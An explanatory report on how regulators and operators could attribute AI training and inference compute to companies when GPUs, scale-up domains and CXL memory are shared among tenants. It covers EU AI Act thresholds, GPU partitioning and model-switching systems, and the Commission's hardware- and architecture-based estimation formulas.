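# Attributing AI compute use when accelerators and memory are pooled

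## Why compute is counted, and why sharing hardware makes it harder

"Compute" means the computing power used to build and run AI models. Since 2023, governments have set compute thresholds in their rules, so a company that trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations takes on extra duties. Several proposals for international agreements on AI use the same measure. Applying such rules requires working out how much compute a particular company used, which is harder when many customers share the same machines.

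### The machines and the companies that use them

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. The most advanced accelerators have high-bandwidth memory inside the chip's package, which keeps the numbers that make up a model close to the circuits that multiply them. An accelerator needs a host, a server with an ordinary processor and an operating system, to start programs and feed them data. A server commonly holds eight accelerators. Servers sit in racks, which are tall cabinets with power and network connections, and rows of racks fill a data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whose servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding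 networking, storage and cooling.

The operator is the company that runs the infrastructure. An operator that sells access to others is a compute provider. AI firms often rent from one because building the infrastructure costs so much up front, as Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A tenant is a customer account to which the operator assigns some of the hardware. A model developer is the company that designs and trains a model. One firm can have several of these roles. For example, some AI companies run their own data centres, so the developer's supplier is another department of the same company.

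### Work done and speed

The rules count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A total in FLOP measures work done, like kilometres driven, and FLOP per second measures speed, like kilometres per hour.

Heim and Koessler (2024) work through an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Nvidia's A100 accelerator has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in one common number format. One A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need about 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week.

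Real jobs run below peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. An accelerator-hour (one accelerator reserved for one hour) is therefore a poor guide to work done unless someone also knows the utilisation.

The notation for compute is easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP for the total and FLOPS, with a capital S, for the speed, while other writers use a small "s" for the plural. Writing "FLOP per second" avoids the confusion, which matters because both quantities have appeared in the same rule. US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set one reporting duty for anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations and another for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly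 that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. A later order revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

### Why governments picked compute

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control. It is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house them. It is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if only by unplugging the network. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speeds. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, which also makes compute easier to control. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because once a dataset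 or a paper is public, copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them.

Compute has also grown as models have become more capable. According to the same paper, the compute used to train notable systems rose by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Developers paid for it because more compute had reliably produced better models.

Sharing hardware does little harm to detectability or excludability. A data centre with a hundred customers is as large and uses as much power as one with a single customer, and its operator can still lock any of them out. But sharing does make compute harder to quantify. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the capacity of a set of hardware from the compute that went into a particular model. Capacity can be calculated from the number and type of chips, but calculating the compute behind a model requires knowing which chips were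 used for it, for how long and how heavily.

They also describe compute as rivalrous, meaning that while one actor is using some computing power, nobody else can use it. This is true of each operation but not of each chip, since two customers can run programs on one accelerator within the same hour. Every operation still belongs to one program or the other, but counting chips does not show which.

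### What a threshold does

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty begins. The leading example is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model (one fit for many tasks) has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model then counts as posing systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm.

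The developer must notify the European Commission, assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The notification is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An amendment passed that summer postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

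Passing 10^25 FLOP is one trigger, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on other criteria, including its number of users and the tools it can access.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede much of the critics' objection that counting operations is a poor way to find dangerous models. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (a measure of its errors in training), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect and errors can build up across them, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms also lower the compute that a given ability requires, and refinement after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

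A newer version of the objection concerns inference, the running of a finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy inference compute could bring a model trained below the threshold to the level of those above it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives illustrative figures in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that tries many answers or reasons at length. The effect has limits, though, and according to the 2025 paper, a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Ansari also reports the researcher Sara Hooker's harsher argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and does not always run in the same direction.

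The number of models above a fixed compute threshold is expected to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. The Commission says the threshold is under review. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews to keep it current.

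Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to decide who gets a closer look. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter. A developer can easily work out training compute, and even estimate it before training begins, and a compute provider can check the figure without seeing the model's code or data. Tests of what the model can do should then determine most of the safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute and capability tests the same roles. One precedent outside AI is the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union, though a large audience is not itself a harm. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says benchmarks should supplement it. Ansari criticises training thresholds in *Beyond Training* but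 keeps them as a useful first screen.

That answer is persuasive against the charge of crudeness, but it depends heavily on the count. Regulators can accept a filter that tracks risk loosely if it tracks compute well. If nobody can tell whose operations were counted, the measure loses its main advantage. The counting also gets harder if legislators respond to the inference objection by including inference. Ansari notes that checks on training customers deal with a few large, identifiable clients and long jobs, whereas inference involves a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

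### From a chip to a rule

Attribution means connecting a measured amount of compute to someone whom a rule binds. The connection has four links:

1. Accelerator to job: which program was the chip working on, and for how much of its work?
2. Job to account: which customer account was the program running for?
3. Account to legal person: which company or individual stands behind the account?
4. Legal person to rule: which law, export control or treaty duty applies to that person, for that use?

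If a developer rents 1,000 eight-accelerator servers for three months and nobody else may use them, every operation on those 8,000 chips comes from that developer's jobs. The operator hardly needs to inspect the workloads to attribute the compute, and if the developer is doing one long training run, essentially all of it goes to that one job. The operator can calculate an upper limit on the compute from the chips rented and the length of the rental, then refine it with an estimate of utilisation. Heim and colleagues think it likely that compute providers can measure a customer's compute from billing records and basic technical data, much of which they already collect.

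The EU's notification procedure assumes something similar. Recital 112 explains that developers can know early whether they will cross the compute threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the compute in advance. This is reasonable for a block of dedicated servers, but less so where the allocation changes from hour to hour.

In a pool, several hosts or customers draw on the same accelerators or memory, and their shares change over time. An accelerator may run two customers' jobs one after the other or both at once. A job may start on one group of chips and finish on another, with some of its data in memory that belongs to neither. An inspector who knows which chip was used therefore can't tell which job it was running. Even if the inspector can identify the job, it may be unclear how much compute each customer used, since an operator can run a single copy of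 a model that answers requests from hundreds of customers together. The only record of who had which hardware, and when, may be in the operator's own scheduling software.

Identifying the legal person behind an account, and the rule that applies, can be difficult whether or not the hardware is shared. A company can use a subsidiary or a shell company to rent either whole servers or slices of them.

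Pooling removes an easy way to check a doubtful compute figure. Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms found that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. When a company uses dedicated servers, an inspector who distrusts its report can count the machines and multiply by the compute each can supply. In a pool, the same calculation gives only the combined total for all users.

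### A pool with two tenants

Suppose an operator runs a pool of 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, or about three times that of an A100. Together they can perform 10^19 FLOP per second. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the pool's peak capacity for the month is

10^19 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP.

Two tenants, A and B, use the pool during that month. The pool offers 7.2 million accelerator-hours, and each tenant holds half of them. A's jobs achieve 60% utilisation and B's only 20%, perhaps because B's chips spend more of their time waiting for data. As the hours are equal, the average utilisation is 40%, and the work that the pool executes comes to

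0.40 × 2.59 × 10^25 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

The capacity is more than two and a half times the EU's threshold, while the executed work is barely above it. Neither total is enough to determine whether anyone has a duty to notify, because the threshold applies to the training of a single model. If A and B are two accounts of one developer, and all the executed work went into training one model, that developer has exceeded the threshold. If they are unrelated companies training separate models, whether either has exceeded it depends on how the month's compute is divided between them. They reserved equal time but did unequal work, so there is more than one defensible way to divide it.

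## How accelerators and memory are pooled

A and B could be sharing their 10,000 accelerators in several ways. On a dedicated server, an accelerator runs one program for one customer and uses memory in the same machine. Operators have relaxed each of these restrictions in some systems, mostly to save money, because they pay for an accelerator even when it is idle. Some of these systems run in commercial data centres today, while others exist only as laboratory prototypes or simulations.

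### Sharing one accelerator

Nvidia's GPUs offer three ways to run several programs on one chip. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the default, time-slicing. Each program with work waiting gets the whole GPU for a fixed interval, and then the next program takes its turn. The GPU does no calculation during the changeover. At any instant it calculates for at most one program, although it may copy data for another at the same time.

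Those programs may belong to different customers. Nvidia's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types* lists time-sliced virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines take turns on one chip. A virtual machine is a software copy of a whole computer, and cloud companies rent each one out separately.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on one chip at the same instant. An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of circuits that do its arithmetic, and different programs can use different ones. A user can cap each program at a percentage of the total. Each program has its own memory addresses, but the programs share the chip's memory capacity and bandwidth, so one can slow another down.

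Since the Volta generation, programs using MPS have submitted work directly to the GPU, up to 48 of them at a time, according to slides from OLCF (2021), the supercomputing facility at Oak Ridge in the United States. On a current chip, then, no central program handles every submission and could keep a log of them. Schieffer and colleagues describe a server program that passes on all the work, but that was how older chips did it.

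Programs that share an accelerator through MPS rarely belong to different customers, though. A fatal error in one program can also end the others, which is why Schieffer and colleagues call MPS unsuitable for sharing between users. According to Nvidia's *When to Use MPS*, it contains errors only to a limited extent. Many operators use Kubernetes to place programs on servers, and its documentation page *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for workloads that cooperate. An inspector who finds MPS in use may be unable to tell how much work each job did, but can usually assume that the jobs belong to one account.

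Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is better suited to sharing a GPU among strangers. It divides the hardware into as many as seven instances, each with its own multiprocessors, cache and share of high-bandwidth memory. Programs treat each instance as a separate GPU, so the number of devices a tenant has may not equal the number of chips; seven devices could be seven GPUs or parts of one. Nvidia supports MIG on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, and Google Cloud offers it on chips from the A100 to the GB200, according to *Running multi-instance GPUs*.

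The instances come in fixed sizes. In Nvidia's names, the number before the "g" is the instance's nominal share of the chip's computing power, in sevenths, and the second number is its memory in gigabytes. Schieffer and colleagues measured the actual sizes on a 96 GB H100. They ran a calculation that kept one multiprocessor busy for a known time, then added copies until the total time doubled, which meant that one copy had to wait for a free multiprocessor.

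| Instance | Most per chip | Nominal share of computing power | Multiprocessors | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.12gb | 7 | 14% | 16 | 12% |
| 1g.24gb | 4 | 14% | 26 | 20% |
| 2g.24gb | 3 | 29% | 32 | 24% |
| 3g.48gb | 2 | 43% | 60 | 45% |
| 4g.48gb | 1 | 57% | 64 | 48% |
| 7g.96gb | 1 | 100% | 132 | 100% |

The instance names are at best a rough guide to how much of the chip each instance gets. One type of "1g" instance has over 60% more multiprocessors than the other, and seven of the smallest instances leave 20 of the chip's 132 multiprocessors unused. The instances are also not fully separate, because they share one power supply. When the chip reaches its power limit, it slows down, so heavy work in one instance can slow the others.

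MIG has an advantage for record-keeping. An operator can't change how a GPU is divided while programs are running, so the configuration at the start of a job still holds at the end. MLOPart, a newer feature of MPS, lacks this advantage. According to Nvidia, it divides a GPU without strict isolation, and users can set it up without administrator rights. A tenant could therefore subdivide a GPU without the operator having a record of it.

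### Switching accelerators between models

Programs that share a chip in these ways normally stay in its memory, which soon runs out. An 80 GB GPU holds at most two models of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model, also called its weights). Companies that offer thousands of models need to fit far more on each GPU, because most of the models are seldom used. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of 779 models in Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio received only 1.35% of the requests but tied up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

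An operator could load a model when a request arrives and unload it once the answer is finished. Xiang and colleagues show why this saves less than one might expect. Suppose there are *M* models, requests for each arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and an answer takes *T* seconds on average. The expected number of models that are busy at any moment is

E[*m*] = *M* × (1 − e^(−λ*T*)).

In one example, 100 models each receive 0.037 requests per second, and an answer takes 16.79 seconds. The whole service gets fewer than four requests per second, yet about 46 models are busy at once. If a GPU has to finish an answer before it can switch models, the operator needs about 46 GPUs.

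The Aegaeon system can switch a GPU from one model to another in the middle of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a GPU can produce tokens faster than users need them. Suppose the operator has promised a token every 0.1 seconds and the GPU takes 0.025 seconds to produce one. The GPU runs each of three models in turn for three seconds, writing 120 tokens for each conversation, and spends another three seconds in total switching between models. A full round therefore takes 12 seconds. At the promised pace, 120 tokens also last 12 seconds, so every user gets a steady stream of text even though each model runs on the GPU for only a quarter of the time.

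To switch models, Aegaeon copies the old model's KV cache (the intermediate results a model keeps for each conversation) to the host's memory, then loads the new model's weights and restores its KV cache. Starting the serving software for a 13-billion-parameter model can take almost 27 seconds without optimisation. Aegaeon keeps most of that software running and often fetches the next model's weights in advance, so the switch takes less than a second. It also uses separate GPUs to process prompts and to generate answers, so a single request passes through at least two accelerators, each of which may serve several models within a few seconds.

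The paper's figure of seven models per GPU comes from tests in which ten GPUs generated answers for up to 70 models. It excludes the six GPUs that processed the prompts. Alibaba has also put the system into a trial deployment with real customers, where 213 of Nvidia's H20 GPUs replaced 1,192 in serving 47 models, a reduction of 82%. Average GPU utilisation over 70 hours was 48%, compared with 13% to 34% before, although monitoring software does not necessarily define utilisation as the share of peak arithmetic speed. The deployment still had four or five GPUs for every model, partly because Alibaba keeps spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns, so the test figure should not be applied to the commercial service. Alibaba Cloud (2025) confirms that it uses Aegaeon's core technologies in Model Studio.

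*Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reallocates GPU memory among models as their needs change. Serving software usually reserves a large block of GPU memory when it starts and keeps it even while the model is idle. Prism gives each model a large range of addresses but attaches physical memory to them only as the model needs it, in pages of 2 MB. When a model is less busy, other models on the same GPU can use the pages it releases. If it stays idle and memory is short, Prism moves it to the host's memory. Prism can also move a model to a less crowded GPU, and the old copy keeps answering requests until the new one is ready.

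The models on a pooled GPU can change quickly. During ten minutes of a test with eight models on two GPUs, Prism reloaded models twice and moved them between GPUs three times. Moving a model of 8 billion parameters took about 20 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues also examined traffic from two commercial providers and from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. On average, between 23% and 50% of the models were active at once, and the set of active models changed between 54 and 766 times an hour. An operator that logged what was on its GPUs once an hour would miss nearly all of those changes.

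Yu and colleagues report that companies already run Prism's memory-sharing software, kvcached, in clusters totalling more than 10,000 GPUs, though not all of those GPUs necessarily use the rest of Prism. Two unnamed companies tested the full system by sending the same requests to two identical clusters, one with Prism and one without. With Prism, one company's GPUs produced 3.9 times as many tokens on average, and the other company earned 2.9 times as much revenue per GPU.

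### Accelerators behind switches and in racks

In both Aegaeon and Prism, every GPU stays attached to its own server, and software pools the GPUs by deciding where to send each request. Other systems go further and separate the accelerator from its host. A switch between a set of hosts and a set of accelerators lets the operator assign an accelerator to a different host without recabling. Software can get a similar result over an ordinary network by intercepting a program's instructions to its GPU and forwarding them to a GPU in another server. With either method, a program may run on one machine while its arithmetic happens on another, so an inventory of which chips are in which server is little help in determining who is using them.

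Rack-scale systems join accelerators together instead. The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so engineers split the calculations across several chips, which have to exchange results many times for every token. Ordinary data-centre networks are too slow for this. In the cluster on which Yu and colleagues tested Prism, the links between the eight GPUs in a server carried 600 gigabytes per second, 48 times as much as the network between servers, which carried 12.5 gigabytes (100 gigabits) per second.

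Engineers call a group of accelerators joined by fast links a scale-up domain. A domain used to fit inside a single server, but commercial products now extend it further. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 GPUs in a rack, and Google's TPU pods link thousands of chips through dedicated connections. Whether a rule should treat the linked chips as one machine depends on where a cluster ends.

For attribution, the important change is that the chip is no longer the natural unit of work. Prism's scheduler treats a group of GPUs that jointly run one model as indivisible. A chip may also be used for work assigned to other chips in its domain. To load a model faster, Prism splits the model's weights into pieces, sends them through several GPUs in the server at once, and collects them on the GPU that needs them. A GPU running one customer's model can therefore briefly carry weights from another customer's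 model. *Aqua* (Vijaya Kumar, Antichi and Singh, 2024) proposes using the fast links to move some data elsewhere in the domain when a surge of requests fills a GPU's memory.

A domain that one tenant rents whole is as easy to account for as a large server. Accounting gets harder when the operator divides the domain. Google Cloud lists the GB200, the building block of Nvidia's rack, as supporting MIG, so chips designed to work in groups of 72 can also each be split into seven parts.

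### Memory outside the server

Cloud companies have a separate reason to pool ordinary memory. Once customers have rented all the processor cores in a server, nobody can use the leftover memory. *AQUIFER* (Hu, Li and Yang, 2026) cites measurements that put this "stranded" memory at 25–35% of the total in Microsoft's Azure clusters and at 45% on average in Alibaba's. If several servers could share one pool of memory, each would need less of its own.

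One of the two main ways to connect such a store is remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read or write another's memory over the network without involving the other's processor. It can reach across a whole data centre, and most large cloud companies already have the equipment. However, a program can't use the remote memory directly. When it needs data that isn't in local memory, it has to wait while software fetches a copy, commonly in blocks of 4 kilobytes.

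Compute Express Link (CXL) is a newer standard that runs over PCIe, the connection that servers use for accelerators and other devices. A processor can read memory attached through CXL with the same instructions that it uses for its own. This is faster than remote direct memory access (RDMA), but the cables are short, and a single memory device can serve only about 8 to 16 processors. *TRENV-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on real hardware by running serverless functions, which are small programs that a cloud company starts on demand. The functions ran up to 3.5 times faster with CXL than with RDMA.

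*CXL-ClusterSim* (Goswami, Babaie et al., 2026) distinguishes two uses of a CXL memory device. In pooling, each segment of the memory belongs to at most one host at a time, and management software can reassign it. In sharing, several hosts use the same segment at once. Version 2.0 of the CXL standard formally covers only static partitions, with a separate region for each host. Version 3.0 added sharing, along with hardware that prevents a host from using an outdated copy of data that another host has changed.

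A multi-headed device is a memory unit with several ports, so several hosts can connect to it without a switch. SK Hynix has demonstrated one that gives up to eight hosts access to as much as a terabyte. *CMM-MP* (Wasef, Sun and colleagues, 2026) dates these devices to CXL 3.0, but Hu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both describe them working under CXL 2.0. Some let several hosts use the same region of memory, so software has to prevent conflicts. Aquifer prevents them with rules about which host owns the data, and TrEnv-X by sharing only data that no host may change.

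Shared memory is much harder to assign to a user than partitioned memory. A partition has one host at a time, and the management software tracks which one. TrEnv-X stores a single copy of code that many functions need. Functions on different servers read that same copy, so no ownership record could assign it to just one function.

Switches would let more hosts reach the same memory, but Hu and colleagues doubt that switches will become common soon, citing their cost, the difficulty of sending clean signals over longer cables, and warnings from cloud providers. The first commercial CXL switch they know of is a Marvell product launched in early 2026. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CXL-CCL*, instead call an XConn switch the first, and used one in their experiments. A processor took 658 nanoseconds to read memory through the XConn switch, compared with 214 nanoseconds for memory in its own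 server.

Samsung's engineers avoid CXL switches. In the system that Wasef and colleagues describe, each host has a memory card that appears to it as one very large local memory, so applications need no changes. A table in the card shows where each address is actually stored, and if the data is on another host's card, the first card fetches it over Ethernet. An application waits about 2.7 microseconds for data, roughly four times as long as the processor in Xu and colleagues' test.

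Most of this work is for hosts. TrEnv-X and Aquifer run serverless functions, and Samsung's real-world tests used a database and a search program. Accelerators could use pooled memory too, but it is far too slow for them to calculate from directly. Xu and colleagues moved data between a GPU and the CXL pool at about 20 gigabytes per second, while the H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested read its own high-bandwidth memory at around 3,400 gigabytes per second. A model of 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes in a common format, and a GPU has to read essentially all of it to generate each token. That takes about 8 milliseconds from high-bandwidth memory and would take 1.3 seconds from the pool. Accelerators therefore copy what they need into their own memory and calculate from there.

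Nvidia's Grace Hopper is a partial exception. A link of 450 gigabytes per second in each direction lets its GPU work directly on data in the memory of the processor beside it. Schieffer and colleagues used this link to run programs slightly too big for their MIG instance. But that memory belongs to the GPU's own host and is not a pool.

CXL-CCL instead uses pooled memory to exchange data between GPUs. When GPUs in several servers train a model together, they must repeatedly combine their results, normally by sending messages over a network such as InfiniBand. In CXL-CCL, each GPU copies its results into the pool and sets a marker to show that they are ready. The other GPUs then copy the results into their own memory. With one switch and six memory cards, a language-model training test ran 1.11 times as fast as it did over 200-gigabit InfiniBand, and the connecting hardware cost less than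 half as much. The same GPUs still did the arithmetic, but their traffic went through shared memory, so someone monitoring the InfiniBand network would not see it.

Pooled CXL memory is at a much earlier stage than GPU sharing. Xu and colleagues note that most CXL devices on sale only add memory to a single server. Huang and colleagues cite a commercial pool of up to 7.5 terabytes for up to 12 servers, but Hu and colleagues had to emulate the hardware for Aquifer, and CXL-ClusterSim simulates designs that few people could otherwise test. For at least the next few years, an inspector is much more likely to encounter a GPU shared by several models than a training run that depends on pooled memory.

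### Accelerators that both serve customers and help with training

An accelerator can also switch between purposes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and has its weights adjusted to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts are called rollouts, and they took up more than 70% of the training time in the workloads that Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured in *ROSE*. A rollout uses the hardware in much the same way as ordinary service to a customer, since in both cases a model is reading and writing text.

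Operators buy enough GPUs to serve customers at peak times, so many are underused the rest of the day. Gao and colleagues replayed 24 hours of recorded traffic on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs and found that it used 18.9% of their computing capacity and 14.3% of their memory. Their system, ROSE, uses the spare capacity to generate rollouts for a model in training. It keeps that model and the one serving customers in each GPU's memory, but runs only one at a time. Before running rollouts, ROSE estimates how much time the GPU can spare before a customer's next token is due. If customer traffic surges, ROSE halves the memory available to rollouts and cancels some of them, which are then restarted on other GPUs.

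A rollout can consist of many turns, and ROSE may send each one to a different GPU. Some of those GPUs may be in a different data centre from the one used for training. After every training step, the system updates the model copies there by sending only the weights that have changed, usually less than 5% of the total. This took about 21 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters.

ROSE raised training throughput by an average of 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed set of GPUs, while customers' requests still met their deadlines. These results come from experiments with replayed traffic on up to 64 serving GPUs, not from a commercial service. *Resource Multiplexing in Tuning and Serving Large Language Models* presents a similar system, LLMStation, which tunes one model on the same GPUs that serve another.

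With ROSE, both kinds of work belong to one organisation, so the purpose of the compute can change without the account changing. Suppose tenant B uses its half of the 10,000-accelerator pool only to serve customers. At 20% utilisation, it would use about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the month. If B raised utilisation to 40% by running rollouts in some of the idle time, another 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would go towards training a new model. B's bill for accelerator-hours and the list of chips assigned to it would not change.

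## Which quantity is counted: operations, hours or capacity

Tenant B can double the work its accelerators do without reserving more hours. Dividing the month's compute between A and B therefore requires choosing a unit first, and people use "compute" for at least four different quantities.

Peak capacity is the most arithmetic that a set of hardware could do in a given time. An inspector can calculate it from an inventory and the manufacturer's data sheets. A rule can also set a threshold for speed alone, as Executive Order 14110 did for computing clusters.

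Accelerator-hours measure how much hardware someone reserved and for how long. Scher and Thiergart (2024) base a way to check treaty compliance on them in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did, inspectors would test its accuracy, and the operator would then show that too few accelerator-hours remained for a forbidden training run.

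Executed operations are all the arithmetic that the accelerators did. Required operations are the arithmetic needed for the model's mathematics, excluding any calculations that the software repeated. The training thresholds in EU and US state law are totals of operations, and the EU's guidance comes closest to counting required operations.

Each quantity leads to the next:

accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak speed = peak capacity

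peak capacity × utilisation = executed operations

executed operations − repeated work = required operations

Each step needs information that is harder to get than the last, which is one reason to use hours when the operator might cheat. A verifier who distrusts the reported utilisation can assume that every unexplained hour ran at full speed. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million accelerator-hours on the 10,000-accelerator pool. An operator who can account for all but 2.5 million of the month's 7.2 million hours has therefore ruled out a run of that size on the pool that month. Scher and Thiergart warn that this argument is hard to make with most methods of classifying what chips are doing, and that a determined state could spread a run over several sites.

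### Estimating operations from the hardware

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods of estimating compute for the EU's threshold, but developers may use any method that is accurate enough. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The hardware-based method uses the formula

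*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of accelerators, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each accelerator in FLOP per second, and *U* the average utilisation.

One of the Commission's examples is an image-generating model whose published description gives 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100. The Commission takes the peak speed as 300 trillion FLOP per second and the utilisation as 50%:

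200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP,

which it rounds to 10^23. The hours come from the developer, but the 50% is an assumption. At 40% the answer would be 8.6 × 10^22. The difference could matter, because the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is a general-purpose model at all.

Another example shows why GPU-hours are hard to interpret without knowing the type of chip. A language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on the H100, less than twice as many as the image model. Using the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and the same assumed utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about six times as much as for the image model.

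The formula assumes that the number of accelerators stays constant. If it changes, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. Suppose a tenant holds 2,000 of the pool's accelerators for ten days, 8,000 for the next ten and 5,000 for the last ten. With constant utilisation, the total is the same as for 5,000 accelerators over the whole 30 days. If the tenant's share changed as often as the set of active models in the traffic that Yu and colleagues examined, the month would have between about 39,000 and 550,000 periods. A computer could still add these up easily, provided that the scheduling software had recorded every change.

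The Commission tells developers who use several types of chip to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This works if all the types have the same utilisation. Suppose a job runs on 1,000 new accelerators with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 60% utilisation, and on 1,000 older ones with a peak of 3 × 10^14, at 20%. Together they perform 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Using the average peak and the average utilisation gives 5.2 × 10^17, which is 21% too low. Calculating each type separately avoids the error, and operators will probably need to do this for a pool they have expanded over several years.

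### Estimating operations from the model

The architecture-based method ignores the hardware and counts the operations in the model's own calculations. For large dense language models, the Commission gives the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. The six comes from two stages. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts what follows, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations for each. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

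"Dense" means that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, putting the larger number into the formula overstates the compute tenfold.

The formula also omits some work that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. The omitted work is roughly *n*/(12*d*) times the counted work, where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *d* is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). For a model of width 10,000 processing 120,000 tokens, the two amounts are equal. The Commission's footnote on this point appears to contain a slip. It compares *n*/12 with the number of parameters, whereas the paper it cites, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues,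 2020), compares *n*/12 with the width. A model with a few million parameters could process a million tokens at once and still pass the footnote's test. Developers who train on very long texts should count the extra work directly.

This method suits a pool because it doesn't depend on which chips did the work or how often the job moved, but the operator usually knows neither *P* nor *D*. The developer knows both, and the operator knows *N*, *L* and *H*, so each can make an estimate that the other can't easily make alone. Erben and colleagues, whose study the Commission's research centre published, suggest checking declared figures by testing whether the two methods agree. They also want standard methods for complex designs. Their evidence has gaps. Among the makers of the new reasoning models, they found that only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it allocated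 compute, so they relied partly on informal conversations with AI companies' employees.

### Which work counts as training

A developer can apply either formula to the wrong set of operations. The Commission defines training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct totals. To decide whether a model is general-purpose (the 10^23 test), a developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts cumulative compute, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

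The annex gives examples for the cumulative count:

| Activity | Must the developer include it? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
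| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | No |
| Training a parent model from which this one learns by distillation (imitating its outputs) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

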